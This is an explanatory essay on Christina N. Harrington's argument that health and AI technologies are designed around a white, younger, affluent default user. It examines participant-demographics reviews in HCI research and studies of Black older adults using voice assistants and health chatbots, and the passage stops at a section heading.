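# Christina N. Harrington on Whose Needs AI and Health Technologies Are Built Around

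## Harrington's argument and where she makes it

Christina N. Harrington is a designer and a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them. She joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as an assistant professor in 2021, and she directs the Equity and Health Innovations Design Research Lab there. She studies health technology and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. She argues that when design teams decide how these products should work, they picture a default user, often without saying so, who is roughly someone white, younger and comfortably off, and that people further from that picture benefit less from the products.

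Harrington came to the subject through engineering and has worked in the industry she criticizes. When she told a high school counselor that she wanted to build electronics, the counselor suggested electrical engineering, and nobody mentioned design, as she told Maurice Cherry in *Dr. Christina N. Harrington*, a 2021 episode of his podcast *Revision Path*. At Virginia Tech she followed two friends into an industrial design class and took up the minor. Her senior project was a sensor to detect cars coming up fast on joggers and cyclists. She then designed radio systems for government customers at Motorola. She hated the job, which kept her in a cubicle eight or nine hours a day, talking to nobody. She went back to school for a master's in industrial design at North Carolina State and a doctorate at Georgia Tech, which she finished in 2017, and then held posts at Northwestern and DePaul. Women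 Talk Design's speaker profile, *Christina Harrington*, says she has also worked for Apple and Lenovo.

She has also worked with Google. Data & Society's *Christina Harrington*, a profile from her 2022–23 fellowship at that research institute, describes her as a visiting faculty researcher at the company. She still had some connection to Google in 2026, when Google Research's *Google at CHI 2026*, a program for the main HCI conference, listed her as co-author of an item on participatory AI and social justice. Google's smart speaker is one of the devices she has studied most closely.

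### The four claims

Her argument comes apart into four claims, each of which leans on the one before.

1. Designers and researchers leave some groups out.
2. The products then fit those groups badly.
3. People in those groups use the products less, or gain less when they do use them.
4. Gaps in health between groups widen.

Nearly all of this argument appears in the abstract of a talk she gave at the University of Washington in October 2020, published by DUB, the university's HCI and design group. She wrote that older adults marginalized by race, gender, sexuality or class "are not considered as central to the design of these systems," and called the resulting mismatch "technological dissonance." She argued that fewer of these older adults then adopt the systems, their health suffers, and the systems become "the very cause of health inequities." A health inequity is an avoidable and unfair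 difference in health or care between groups, so she is criticizing these systems as well as predicting their effects.

Harrington's claim is probably too strong. Racial and income gaps in health are much older than the wearables and online patient portals she was talking about, and she hedged the sentence herself with "one might argue." Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) were more careful in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, after watching Black older adults ask a Google Home health questions. They wrote that they "suspect" people whose dialect differs from Standard English may give up on the device over time, and they described digital exclusion as "aggravated by and contributing to existing lines of inequality and poverty." This version of the argument, in which technology makes an old gap somewhat worse, is much easier to defend and still gives reason to worry.

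A story from the *Revision Path* interview shows how the middle of the chain is supposed to work, with a poor fit leading someone to stop using a product. Cherry had bought his mother a smart speaker, but its assistant, Alexa, could not recognize her accent, and she ended up giving the speaker to him. Nothing in the story suggests that her health suffered. To connect disuse to worse health, the argument needs a premise missing from the 2020 abstract, that the product does its users some good, because people lose nothing by leaving a step counter in a drawer if it makes nobody healthier.

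Harrington is unlikely to take that premise for granted. "Technology is not always the solution," she told Tony Ho Tran in *How to Design for the Margins* (2020), an interview for a magazine aimed at user researchers, where she also complained of designers who know what they want to make before they have talked to anyone. There seems to be some tension here, because if many health gadgets don't address what people need, it is unclear how going without them could widen a health gap.

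Part of the answer lies in an example she gave Cherry. During the pandemic, she saw updates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, including where to get tested, on Twitter and Instagram. Cherry's parents, in rural Alabama, had no computer or internet connection, and he told them the news by telephone. Information people needed had moved online, where some of them could not reach it, and that would be a problem however good Twitter was as a health product. The claim about health gaps therefore looks strongest where an agency or clinic has moved an existing service onto a device, and weakest for gadgets that promise a new benefit.

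In the same interview, Harrington said that many people are busy creating technologies for the year 2032 while others are still trying to get "caught up to the year 2005." She was referring to people who asked what a Google Home was, or were surprised to hear that it could keep track of a doctor's appointment.

That remark combines two problems. Households without broadband are kept offline by price and missing cables, whereas the speaker that Cherry gave his mother failed because Alexa could not recognize her accent. A subsidy would help only with the first problem; the second requires better speech recognition. Harrington has reason to mention both, since the same people often face both, but only the second comes from designers' assumptions about users. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* separates the two more clearly. Harrington and her co-authors attribute the lower internet use of older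 people from racial minorities to cost and access, not to a lack of interest, and then argue that race and language also affect adoption.

### Who the default user is

"White, younger and better off" is a summary of her position, drawn from remarks about different things. She discussed age and race in the interview with Tran, where she said that health and fitness apps market themselves to "younger, fit guys." She added that someone who is overweight and from a racial or ethnic minority does not see themselves in the app and may not want to use it. She raised money in the same interview, complaining that technology is becoming a matter of "the haves and the have nots." She raised it again in *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* (2019), written with Sheena Erete and Anne Marie Piper. There they criticized a research method, the design workshop, as "an affluent and privileged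 activity" even though its purpose is to share power with participants.

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of studies that use imagined scenarios to think about future technology, quotes a blunter charge, that such scenarios put "the needs of white affluent citizens" at their center. *Ethical considerations of digital health technology in older adult care* cites a 2021 report in which a large minority of Americans aged 50 and over, 39 to 45 percent, felt that designers were not making technology with people of all ages in mind. That finding is about technology in general.

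Harrington wants researchers to study identity dimensions (race, age, income, education and culture) in combination, since each can shape how a person experiences technology. In the April 2024 abstract for Georgia Tech's *IC Spring Seminar Series with Guest Speaker Christina Harrington*, she took up other scholars' call for an "intersectional" account of people's experience with technology, including how race, age and cultural background together affect the way people understand intelligent systems.

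Research on voice assistants shows fairly clearly why considering age and race one at a time is not enough. Harrington and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers studying older users treated them as a single group, defined by age and physical limitation, while those studying Black users worked mainly with young adults. As a result, neither body of research included much about a seventy-year-old Black woman, who belongs to both groups. In *HCI and Older Adults*, Lazar, Brewer and Knowles report wider criticism, beginning in the 2010s, of research that portrayed older adults as incapable with technology, chronically ill and "the same as one another."

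Research can leave people out at two stages. A team may never recruit them, or it may recruit them and then not examine whether their background affected the results, which is easier to miss. Harrington and colleagues point to a trial of an automated exercise coach whose older participants were mostly Black. Its researchers discussed the need to include people of lower economic status, but did not mention race or cultural background as something that might affect use of the device. A reader cannot tell whether the coach suited its Black participants for reasons that would apply to anyone else. If nobody breaks the results down by group, research can hide the problem, because a product that works badly for one group can look fine on average. A review of 174 papers, discussed in the next section, quantifies this omission.

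Harrington doubts researchers' explanation for thin samples, that some communities are hard to recruit and keep. In an April 2022 article about her work at Carnegie Mellon, Megan Harris quoted her on the home visits she used to make to older Black participants, who had food and drinks waiting and were excited to take part. Harrington said that plenty of people with long experience could contribute to the field "if only people would ask." Her hosts had already agreed to see her, so the story can't show how many others would have refused, but it does count against the idea that such people are simply not interested.

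She has since applied the first of the four claims to AI. *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, a 2025 paper listed on her Google Research profile page, opens with the charge that developers are building health AI quickly and "largely without input from racially minoritized communities."

### Whose future designers imagine

Harrington thinks the trouble also begins before a team recruits test users, in what designers are able to imagine. Speculative design is the practice of inventing objects or scenarios from a possible future in order to think about what ought to exist, and its practitioners borrow freely from science fiction. The 2022 essay *All That You Touch, You Change*, whose title comes from Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower*, objects that they borrow from a narrow canon that treats people as outsiders by race and class. A team that takes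 its future from those stories has assumed a default user before it starts designing. Testing the product later on a more varied group of people may fix problems with the interface, but it will not change the team's idea of what the product was for.

She made the point less formally to Cherry. She likes shows set centuries after civilization collapses, and she keeps noticing that the people casting them apparently didn't think to include a single Black character in the year 2442.

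The essay proposes widening the canon, with much of the material coming from Afrofuturism. *Scenarios in Computing Research* describes Afrofuturism, in the words of the artist Sanford Biggers, as a way of reassessing history and imagining the future of the African diaspora through science fiction, technology, music and other arts. In *Freedom Dreams*, a lecture for a Microsoft series on race and technology, Harrington drew on a feminist strand of Afrofuturism that puts Black people, queer people and people of varying abilities at the center of the future. She said she wanted to dismantle the "otherness" often attached to them when people imagine the future. She has also tried this in practice. In *Eliciting Tech Futures Among Black Young Adults*, Harrington and Dillahunt (2021) ran remote design sessions in which the participants imagined the future themselves.

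Fiction certainly reaches the people who build computers. *Scenarios in Computing Research* includes a project that used the television series *Black Mirror* to get computer science students thinking about ethics. It is much harder to trace a particular flaw in a product to fiction. Marketing is enough to explain why a fitness app shows young men running, for example. The essay is therefore best read as a theory of where default users might come from.

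### Markets and motives

The marketing department's explanation is also the obvious objection to Harrington. A new product costs money to develop, so a firm starts with the customers who are most numerous or pay best and hopes to reach the others later. A firm can do this without prejudice. Harrington's own account of why so few people work on basic access is similar. It is "not sexy, innovative work," she told Cherry, and people keep asking her whether she is in AI or virtual reality instead.

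The objection doesn't defeat her argument, because none of the four claims is about motive. Suppose that one firm tests its app only on affluent men in their thirties because its managers look down on everyone else, and another does so because affluent men in their thirties buy the most apps. The two apps will be much the same. An older woman on a low income will find the same wrong assumptions about her life in both, and she will lose as much by giving up on one as on the other. Harrington does criticize designers in moral terms, and told Tran that it is "narcissistic" to walk into a community and announce that you know what it needs. But a reader can reject that judgment and still accept all four claims.

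Designers' motives matter more when choosing a remedy. If designers simply didn't know about a large and willing market, showing them the sales figures would be enough. Kim Nguyen, who writes on digital inclusion, makes roughly this case for older people. She calls designing for them a wise investment, citing a projection by AARP, the American lobby for people over 50, that their spending on technology will grow from $140 billion in 2018 to $645 billion in 2050.

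She may well be right about older adults as a whole, but the figure is less reassuring for the people Harrington works with. It is a total in dollars, and a firm pursuing that money will design for the older people who have it. Low-income residents of a Chicago apartment building could wait a long time for that market to serve them. Equity-centered design, the approach Harrington favors, starts from the needs of groups that earlier products served badly and gives those groups a say in what gets built. Harrington acknowledges that this work is slow and needs resources, and the market objection leaves open who will pay for it.

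## Reviews of who takes part in health technology research

Harrington's claim that researchers leave some groups out is the easiest of her four claims to check, because researchers publish descriptions of the people they study. Companies mostly keep their user tests private, so published papers give only indirect evidence of what happens inside a product team.

In *Examining Identity as a Variable of Health Technology Research for Older Adults*, Harrington, Martin-Hammond and Bray (2022) reviewed 174 HCI publications on health technology for older people. They presented the review at CHI, the field's main conference. Harrington later extended the argument to accessibility research. In *Working at the Intersection of Race, Disability, and Accessibility*, Harrington, Desai and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers mostly consider disability separately from the rest of a person's identity.

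### Identity as a variable

A researcher who treats identity as a variable records characteristics such as race, income and education, then checks whether the results differ by them. Suppose 100 older people try an app that reminds them to take their pills, and 85 manage to set it up. The team reports only the overall success rate of 85 percent. But 76 of the 80 white participants succeeded (95 percent), compared with 9 of the 20 Black participants (45 percent). The overall rate is correct, though it mostly reflects the results of the larger group.

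The gap would not show that race was the cause. The 20 might also have been poorer and had older phones, or had less schooling and found the instructions hard to follow. The team could tell these explanations apart only if it had also recorded income and education, which is a practical reason to study the dimensions together, as Harrington wants.

HCI studies are small, which makes it hard to compare how a technology works for different groups. Chen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Collecting and Reporting Race and Ethnicity Data in HCI*, found a median of 28 participants in the CHI papers that reported race. About a tenth of all the people in those papers were Black, which comes to about three in a study of typical size. If two of those three can't set up an app, researchers can't tell whether the app is at fault or the result is due to chance. Splitting 28 people into two racial groups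 and then two income groups leaves seven in each subgroup, even when the sample is perfectly balanced.

So it doesn't make sense for every small usability study to run its own subgroup statistics. A team can instead describe its participants well enough for someone else to pool the results later. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, four of the 15 researchers who responded gave future studies as a reason for collecting race data. A team can also recruit from one neglected group, as Harrington often does, and learn a lot about that group without comparing it with others.

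### Race and class in HCI papers

Schlesinger, Edwards and Grinter (2017), in *Intersectional HCI*, searched the CHI proceedings up to 2016 with more than 50 keywords for gender, race, class and sexuality. They narrowed 13,999 publications to 140 papers, of which 98 focused on gender, 42 on class and 17 on race. Only 24 covered more than one of these categories, and three covered all of them.

The 140 papers are 1 percent of the total, but this understates the share of research on identity. The total includes posters and keynotes, which the researchers removed from their own set, and the search engine reliably matched only titles, abstracts and author keywords. Even though the 140 papers were about identity, many left out race and class when describing their participants or setting. Gender appeared in 85 percent of these papers and age in 64 percent, but socioeconomic class appeared in only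 34 percent and race or ethnicity in 21 percent.

The keyword counts also lend some support to Harrington's idea of an unspoken default user. Twelve papers matched "homeless," but none in the final set matched "middle class" or "working class." None of the 37 papers that matched "women" had "men" in its title, whereas more than half of those that matched "men" mentioned women in the abstract. Researchers seem to name an identity mainly when it departs from what they take to be normal. They do something similar with places. Schlesinger and colleagues noticed that authors working in poorer countries usually described the setting in detail, but the reviewers had to read to the fourth page of one paper to learn whether the study took place in Germany or Florida.

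Chen and colleagues examined how often CHI papers report the racial makeup of their participants. They started with 3,910 papers from 2016 to 2021, used keywords to narrow these to 340, and checked those by hand. Only 93 papers, or 2.4 percent of the original 3,910, gave a racial breakdown and met the review's other criteria.

That figure is probably too low, as Chen, Smith and colleagues acknowledge in *Why, when, and from whom* (2023). Their search found only papers that contained "race," "racial" or "ethnicity" and also "Hispanic," "African American," "Asian" or "Caucasian." It would have missed a paper about an all-Black group that used only the word "Black." They also excluded studies with participants outside the United States and papers with no participants, but still counted both among the 3,910 papers. Reporting may be improving, since 43 of the 93 papers came from 2021 and only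 five from 2016.

A smaller share of the people in those 93 papers were white than one might expect from Harrington's argument. This table compares them, in percent, with the US population and with participants in US drug trials.

| Group | CHI papers reporting race | US population | US drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 64.1 | 60.7 | 64.5 |
| Black | 10.3 | 12.3 | 16 |
| Hispanic | 8.9 | 18 | 15 |
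| Asian | 6.7 | 5.5 | 2 |

Hispanic people had by far the largest shortfall, with a share of participants about half their share of the population. But teams that report race probably also considered it when recruiting, and some set out to study a single minority group. The table doesn't show who took part in the thousands of other papers.

### Missing data on older people

Health researchers call a related problem data absenteeism, the lack of data from underserved populations. *Addressing Data Absenteeism and Technology Chauvinism*, a 2024 study of wearable gloves for older adults, takes the term from Lee and Viswanath. One of its examples is Singapore's National Steps Challenge, which offers free wearables and an app to get people to walk 10,000 steps. Older adults are often underrepresented in data from such programs even though the devices are free, so price can't be the whole explanation.

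For *Data absenteeism in digital health technology research for older adults*, a 2025 systematic review, the same group examined what researchers left out of 58 studies of health apps, wearables and exergames, which are video games that make the player exercise. Of these studies, 48 did not mention race, 39 did not mention education, and only two reported income. About three quarters of the studies were of exergames, so the figures describe research on apps and wearables less well.

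Some studies may not report race because their teams work outside the United States and have no use for American racial categories. That reason doesn't apply to education and income, which vary everywhere and plausibly affect how someone gets on with a new device. The income figure is therefore the most damaging of the three, because readers of nearly all these studies can't tell whether any poor people took part.

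Researchers can be careless even about reporting participants' ages. In *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (2025), a review of systems that people talk or type to, the reviewers found no average age for participants in 37 studies (47 percent). Researchers also don't agree on who is old. According to *Older people's attitudes towards emerging technologies*, a 2023 review, only two papers explained how they had chosen their older participants. One used a cutoff of 65, and the other used the move from work into retirement.

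Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Not Just a Number*, think the problem goes deeper than reporting. They sorted ten years of CHI papers by the idea of age behind them, and argue that age is socially constructed, so what it means to be old depends partly on the society around a person. They also treat age as one of the ways a society ranks people, and use this to explain why older people are disadvantaged by the digital divide. A study that records only age would count two 66-year-old women as the same kind of user, even if one still works in an office and has spent decades at a computer, while the other retired early from a cleaning job with a bad back.

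Older people are also less likely to enter studies. *Smartphone App–Based Survey Deployment Patterns and Longitudinal Response Rate*, a 2025 trial, cites an analysis of eight remote digital health studies in which people aged 60 and over were the least represented age group, though they tended to stay in longer than younger people. It also cites evidence that older people are more likely to go unscreened or unrecruited, or to decline. Harrington's view that many people would contribute if asked fits those whom nobody screened or recruited, but not those who declined.

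These counts cover who took part and what researchers recorded. They support the criticism that researchers often haven't checked whether a product works for everyone, but they aren't evidence that it fails anyone. A pill reminder tested only on white retirees may work just as well for Black retirees, and testing an app on a representative sample doesn't guarantee that it will be useful.

There is some reason to think that researchers would find differences among participants if they checked for them. *Factors influencing technology use among low-income older adults*, a 2023 review, found that even within this group, people who were white, somewhat younger, better educated or less poor were more likely to use technology. These differences were consistent across the studies that looked for them. People can have many reasons for not using a device, so finding out whether poor design is one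 of them requires watching people try it, as Harrington and others have done with voice assistants.

### Whether to record race

Some researchers have reasons for leaving race out. One worry is that readers of a table of results by race will treat race as a fixed trait that explains the results, when the cause may be poverty or discrimination. Another is that participants have to answer one more personal question and trust a stranger with the answer. They would have some reason for distrust, since the US government has used racial data against minorities. University ethics boards, which approve research on people, may also advise against collecting more information than a study needs.

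HCI researchers also don't agree on what they are recording when they record race. *Examining Race in Healthcare-Focused HCI Research* (2023) narrowed 514 articles to 29 and found that some defined race by physical appearance, some by social and cultural differences, and some not at all. Most of the 29 studied patients and other users but not healthcare workers or institutions. This somewhat supports the worry about fixed traits, because a researcher who studies only patients is likely to look to the patients for the cause of a gap.

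In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues point out that the case for not asking about race is circular. Researchers often have to justify a question about race by citing a known difference between groups, but nobody can establish that difference without asking the question. This seems to me the decisive argument against a general rule of not asking.

To address the worry about fixed traits, they say researchers should go on to look for the cause of any difference they find. In their example from medicine, doctors knew that rates of one type of breast cancer differed between Black and white women in the United States. Krieger and colleagues then found higher odds of it among women born in states that had enforced racial segregation by law. Without data on race, no one would have seen a difference to explain, and a researcher who stopped at race might have attributed it to biology.

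Sometimes a team can measure the likely cause directly. Chen and colleagues suggest recording household income, the language people speak at home or, when the product relies on a camera, skin type. For a voice assistant, dialect would probably be more useful than race. But such measures can't replace race entirely, because race affects people partly through how others see them. One study Chen and colleagues cite linked being classified by others as white to better health, whatever race people considered themselves.

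The burden on participants depends partly on how researchers ask questions. In the 2010 census, 37 percent of Hispanic respondents did not identify with any of the races offered, and Chen and colleagues recommend letting people choose more than one category or describe themselves in their own words. *Investigating the concept of participant burden in aging technology research*, a 2020 study, is a poor guide to what Black or Hispanic participants would find burdensome, because 96 percent of its participants were white and 87 percent lived in Oregon.

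Chen and colleagues did not fully agree on whether researchers should always collect race data. One argued that they should. Another, who had run large surveys across many countries, replied that there was little guidance on which categories to use outside the West. European law is another obstacle because it generally prohibits processing data on racial origin, with exceptions that include scientific research. The group settled on asking that the choice be "a deliberate rather than a default decision," which allows a team to leave race out if it has a reason.

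The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, began requiring clinical trials to recruit and report on racial and ethnic minorities after researchers saw large differences in health between racial groups. An app that promises to improve people's health should probably meet the same standard, and it will be hard to find a good reason to exempt health technology tested in the United States.

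## Studies of Black older adults using voice assistants and chatbots

Much of the evidence for Harrington's second claim, that products fit neglected groups badly, comes from the Google Home trial she and her colleagues ran in 2020 and early 2021. A smart speaker ought to suit older people well, since they don't have to type or read small print.

### The Google Home trial

The researchers recruited 34 Black adults from lower-income neighborhoods, 13 in Chicago and 21 in Detroit. Four dropped out because of poor health or trouble with their Wi-Fi. The other 30, including 25 women, were between 60 and 84 years old.

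The participants kept a paper diary for five days. Each day it introduced a website or device, and they wrote down the health questions they would ask it. The researchers then interviewed them about their answers. Finally, each participant tried a Google Home in a one-to-one session, practicing a few commands before working through four scenarios. Three were about a new medication, the symptoms of high blood pressure and a diet for diabetes, and the fourth had no set topic.

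Participants made 12 to 13 queries each on average, though one made only four and another made 31. The most common health topics, with 39 queries each, were managing a chronic illness and the dosage, interactions or side effects of medication. This was partly because the scenarios steered people toward both topics. Some participants mentioned race in their questions. One woman asked for the healthy range for "a 62-year-old African American woman" who was obese and prediabetic, and another participant asked how many of the people infected with the coronavirus were people of color. When asked about race, the Google Home often replied that it did not understand.

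All but two participants had trouble waking the device, which responds only to "Hey Google" or "OK Google." They said "Google," "Hi Google" or "Hello Google" instead, as they might to a person. One participant began 13 of 14 queries with "Google" alone. Participants tried repeating themselves, speaking louder and over-enunciating the name, but these changes don't help when "Hey" is missing. Eventually they asked the researcher or reread the instructions.

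The device also interrupted people. A 72-year-old woman asked, "I'm a borderline diabetic, is there any information on preventions for diabetes?" The Google Home stopped listening after "information," so it gave her general information about glucose intolerance instead of advice on how to avoid becoming diabetic.

People responded to interruptions by changing their rhythm and pronouncing each word more carefully. Several decided they had to plan a question before asking it, which made them pause and take longer. If the device treated a pause as the end of a question, this care may have made the interruptions worse.

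At other times the Google Home let people finish and then said it could not help. One woman got no useful answer when she asked "how do I find if I'm diabetic," but when she changed it to "what do I do if I'm diabetic," the device listed early signs and symptoms. That was the information she had wanted, although her second question literally asks for something else. A man who could not remember the names of his blood pressure drugs asked for some names and got nothing useful. When he asked instead for the medications "on the market," the device listed eight. The software seems to have needed particular wording, which both people found by trial and error, and neither failure looks like a problem with accent.

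### Code-switching

Some participants called adjusting their speech in this way cultural code-switching, which means changing one's speech or manner to fit the norms of a dominant group. For many Black Americans, it includes moving between Standard English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation. Participants talked about speaking with less inflection, choosing different words and avoiding "gonna" and "fixin." "We do it all the time," said the woman whose remark gave the paper its title.

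The effort removed much of the advantage of a voice assistant. One participant said she would have to write her questions down first, and another complained that working out how to ask was "defeating my purpose." When people decided the device would not understand them, they often abandoned the question and asked about something else. Harrington and colleagues distinguish this from rewording, because someone who rewords a question may still get an answer.

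Many participants blamed their own technological skills when the device failed. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), whose authors included Google researchers, also found that speech recognition errors hurt African American users psychologically and made them feel like outsiders. Self-blame may also keep companies from learning about the problem, since people who think they are at fault have little reason to complain.

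Rewording voice assistants' error messages would be an inexpensive partial remedy. In *Voice Assistant Biases Lower Self-Esteem In Black Users, Study Finds* (2024), People of Color in Tech reported on work by Kimi Wenzel and Geoff Kaufman, who interviewed 16 people about problems with voice assistants. They recommend error messages that direct blame away from the user. A message could say that the device missed the end of a question, so that the person knows what to repeat. Better wording would not improve the device's speech recognition, and Wenzel and Kaufman also want companies to train it on more varied speech.

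### Race, age and inexperience

Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of these breakdowns better than unfamiliarity with the technology does. Their study can't establish this, because everyone in it was Black and fairly old, and 17 of the 30 participants had never used a smart speaker. Three of those 17 were not sure what one was. A white 75-year-old using a Google Home for the first time might have had many of the same problems.

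Inexperience is probably enough to explain the trouble with waking the device. Earlier studies of older users had found the same problem, and *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (Seaborn, Sawa and Watanabe, 2024) lists it among the common problems of voice assistants in general. The interruptions are harder to explain, because a slow or hesitant speaker of any race might be interrupted, and the study doesn't show whether the rhythms of AAVE made this more likely.

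The best evidence that race mattered is what participants said about their own speech. They had decades of practice at noticing when a listener wanted Standard English, and Harrington and colleagues reasonably treat this as expertise that came with age. But some participants expected the device to misunderstand them and changed how they spoke before trying it. If someone never uses AAVE with the device, the recordings can't show whether it would have understood them. A direct test would have experienced users and beginners each ask the same questions in both AAVE and Standard English.

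Inexperience probably doesn't explain one participant's trouble with her Amazon Echo Dot. She was 67, worked full-time, had a master's degree and used voice assistants frequently, yet while she was cooking, the device still told her it "didn't get that." Kitchen noise may have contributed.

The sample also leaned toward educated people, with 17 of the 30 participants holding a bachelor's or master's degree. These graduates had probably used Standard English more than many of their neighbors, so the device may work worse for people with less schooling than the study suggests. Moving sessions online during the pandemic made the sample even less representative, because the 19 remote participants needed a computer that could handle video calls.

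*Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a 2025 study of health chatbots for ethnic minorities, found that attitudes and previous experience with chatbots predicted people's comfort with disclosing health information better than age, gender or ethnicity did. This gives some reason to doubt that race matters much, but comfort with disclosing an illness to a chatbot is different from being understood by a voice assistant. Experience and race may also be connected. People whom voice assistants keep misunderstanding will probably have worse experiences and a lower opinion of the technology, so a statistical model that includes experience and attitudes could understate the effect of race.

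### Speech recognition since 2020

Research on automatic speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text before a voice assistant does anything else, includes the comparison missing from the Google Home study. Researchers usually measure the software's accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The device lost four of the 12 words in the interrupted question about diabetes, an error rate of 33 percent. The rate gives every word equal weight, though the four missing words mattered more than the rest.

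In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, where grammar and vocabulary could not differ, which points to a problem with how the systems matched sounds to words.

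Those figures are too old to show how accurate current products are, but a more recent comparison also found a gap. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognition on patients talking with nurses at home. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review. The two studies used different recordings, and conversation in a patient's home is probably hard to transcribe, so these rates don't mean that the technology got worse after 2020. But the gap of 17 percentage points is about as wide as the one Koenecke and colleagues found, and it appeared in a medical setting.

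The participants had said that devices like the Google Home struggled with the way Black people talk. Their account is more believable because researchers who compared Black and white speakers found the same thing. The comparisons can't show which of the 30 participants' failures came from dialect, but they do show that inexperience and low confidence weren't the only causes.

Language models depend much less on particular wording than the 2020 device did. A current model can tell that someone asking "how do I find if I'm diabetic" wants to know about symptoms and tests. Some designers now try to reduce the user's work further. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a health chatbot built at Google that asks for details before settling on an answer. In a blinded experiment, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this chatbot and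 an ordinary version of Google's Gemini model, in random order. They rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to their concerns.

People still have trouble knowing what to say to these systems. Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when researchers supplied the full description. When laypeople acted out the same scenarios in conversation with the models, performance fell by more than half, largely because people struggled to provide the necessary details. Follow-up questions from the models should help. But in a spoken conversation, speech recognition software has to transcribe each additional answer, so people whose speech it transcribes least accurately would face more errors.

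It is also unclear how well the results apply to the people Harrington studies. Sayres and colleagues interviewed 33 people while developing the chatbot, only four of whom were Black. None of the three interviewees listed as 65 or over was Black, so the chatbot's designers could learn little from the interviews about older Black users, whom earlier research had also missed.

Typing avoids wake words, interruptions and misheard accents, but it brings back the obstacles that smart speakers were supposed to remove. In *Testing 3 Modalities (Voice Assistant, Chatbot, and Mobile App)*, a 2024 study of older Black adults looking for information about dementia, participants struggled with small text and overly complicated steps in the chatbot and app. Low digital literacy was another barrier. Participants valued being able to slow the conversation down or have something repeated with the chatbot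 and the voice assistant.

### A chatbot's apparent race, age and gender

Harrington and Egede (2023), in *Trust, Comfort and Relatability*, used diaries and interviews to study how 30 Black older adults reacted to health chatbots with different apparent races, ages and genders. Participants tended to feel more trust and comfort when a chatbot resembled them in race and age, but they also cared whether it seemed professional, likable and familiar. *Designing with Medical Mistrust* (Baseman, Huda and Arriaga, 2026) cites the same study on older people's doubts about where health technology gets its information and what its makers intend, which changing a chatbot's avatar cannot resolve.

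In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (2026), Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such a persona. In 2022 they showed 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 animated images of a chatbot for scheduling mammograms. In four versions the chatbot was a Black woman named Ebony, either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, with a polite or direct style. A fifth version had no name or face.

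Ebony made little difference to women's trust, which ranged from an average of 3.54 out of 5 for the faceless version without a persona to 3.73 for the polite doctor. The five versions did not differ significantly overall, though the polite doctor scored significantly higher than the faceless version when the researchers compared just those two. No version showed a white doctor, so it is unclear from the experiment whether women trusted Ebony slightly more because she was Black, because she was a doctor or because she had a face.

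The effect of apparent race was also small in *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), an experiment with AI job interviewers that did vary the avatar's race. Participants' cognitive trust, roughly their confidence in the avatar's competence, averaged 5.64 for Black avatars and 5.28 for white avatars. Job interviews are very different from mammograms, but neither experiment suggests that changing a chatbot's appearance would do much to make up for an assistant that gets a third or half of a person's words wrong.

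A persona can also put off the people it is meant to attract. Many women liked seeing a Black character, but 16 of the 383 who saw Ebony described her name as stereotypical, patronizing or otherwise offensive. Others disliked a chatbot claiming that a mammogram had saved its life. The researchers had consulted others about the character. A focus group participant suggested the name, and the founder of a Black breast cancer support organization chose the picture. *Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming* describes an earlier prototype called Sesi, from the Sotho word for "sister." Focus group members objected that this conflated African and Black American experience.

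### A recovery program led by voice

Green, Polite and colleagues (2025), in *Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants*, studied reactions to a voice assistant before anyone had built it. The assistant would guide patients at home through a recovery program written by cancer specialists, covering exercise, nutrition and mental health. The researchers showed 26 Black older adults three videos of the idea in focus groups. Fifteen of them then commented individually on 12 storyboards in which an assistant named Carol looks after an older woman named Nana. Because nobody used a working device, the study provides evidence about whether the program suited the participants, but not about whether the software would have understood them.

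These participants were much better off than the group Harrington usually studies. Seventeen had household incomes above $75,000 and 14 had graduate degrees. Most of them still pointed to moments that seemed designed for a white audience, which suggests that poverty and unfamiliarity with computers aren't the only causes of a poor fit. In one video, the assistant reads *Pride and Prejudice* aloud during breathing exercises, then offers *The Scarlet Letter*, *War and Peace* and *The Great Gatsby*. One man noticed that none of them were "Black books."

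The researchers picked the books at random from a list of free titles on Project Gutenberg, an online library. This is a small example of how a design can assume a default user without anyone intending it. The reading list would be easy to fix once someone pointed out the problem. Speech may be harder to fix, and money doesn't remove the problem, because participants frequently used African American English, a term that includes AAVE, in their interviews.

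Some of their reluctance was unrelated to race. Many participants, including one who had recovered from knee surgery, thought the program was for people frailer than themselves. In another storyboard, Carol detects that Nana has gained 20 pounds and calls her doctor to make an appointment. Several participants could not imagine needing that much help. Because Carol watches people in their homes, it was reasonable that all of them wanted it to get permission before starting an activity.

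Participants also wanted medical advice that took account of race, which is riskier than changing the books. One said that a cholesterol level doctors consider high for white people is a normal baseline for Black people. Green and colleagues cite evidence that cholesterol affects the two groups differently, and they want the program to reflect this. But an average difference in risk doesn't show that a high reading is safe for a particular Black patient. When the Google Home didn't answer questions about race, people went without information they wanted, but an assistant that just confirmed what they already believed could persuade someone to ignore a reading that needs treatment.

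## Community design workshops and the debate over fair AI

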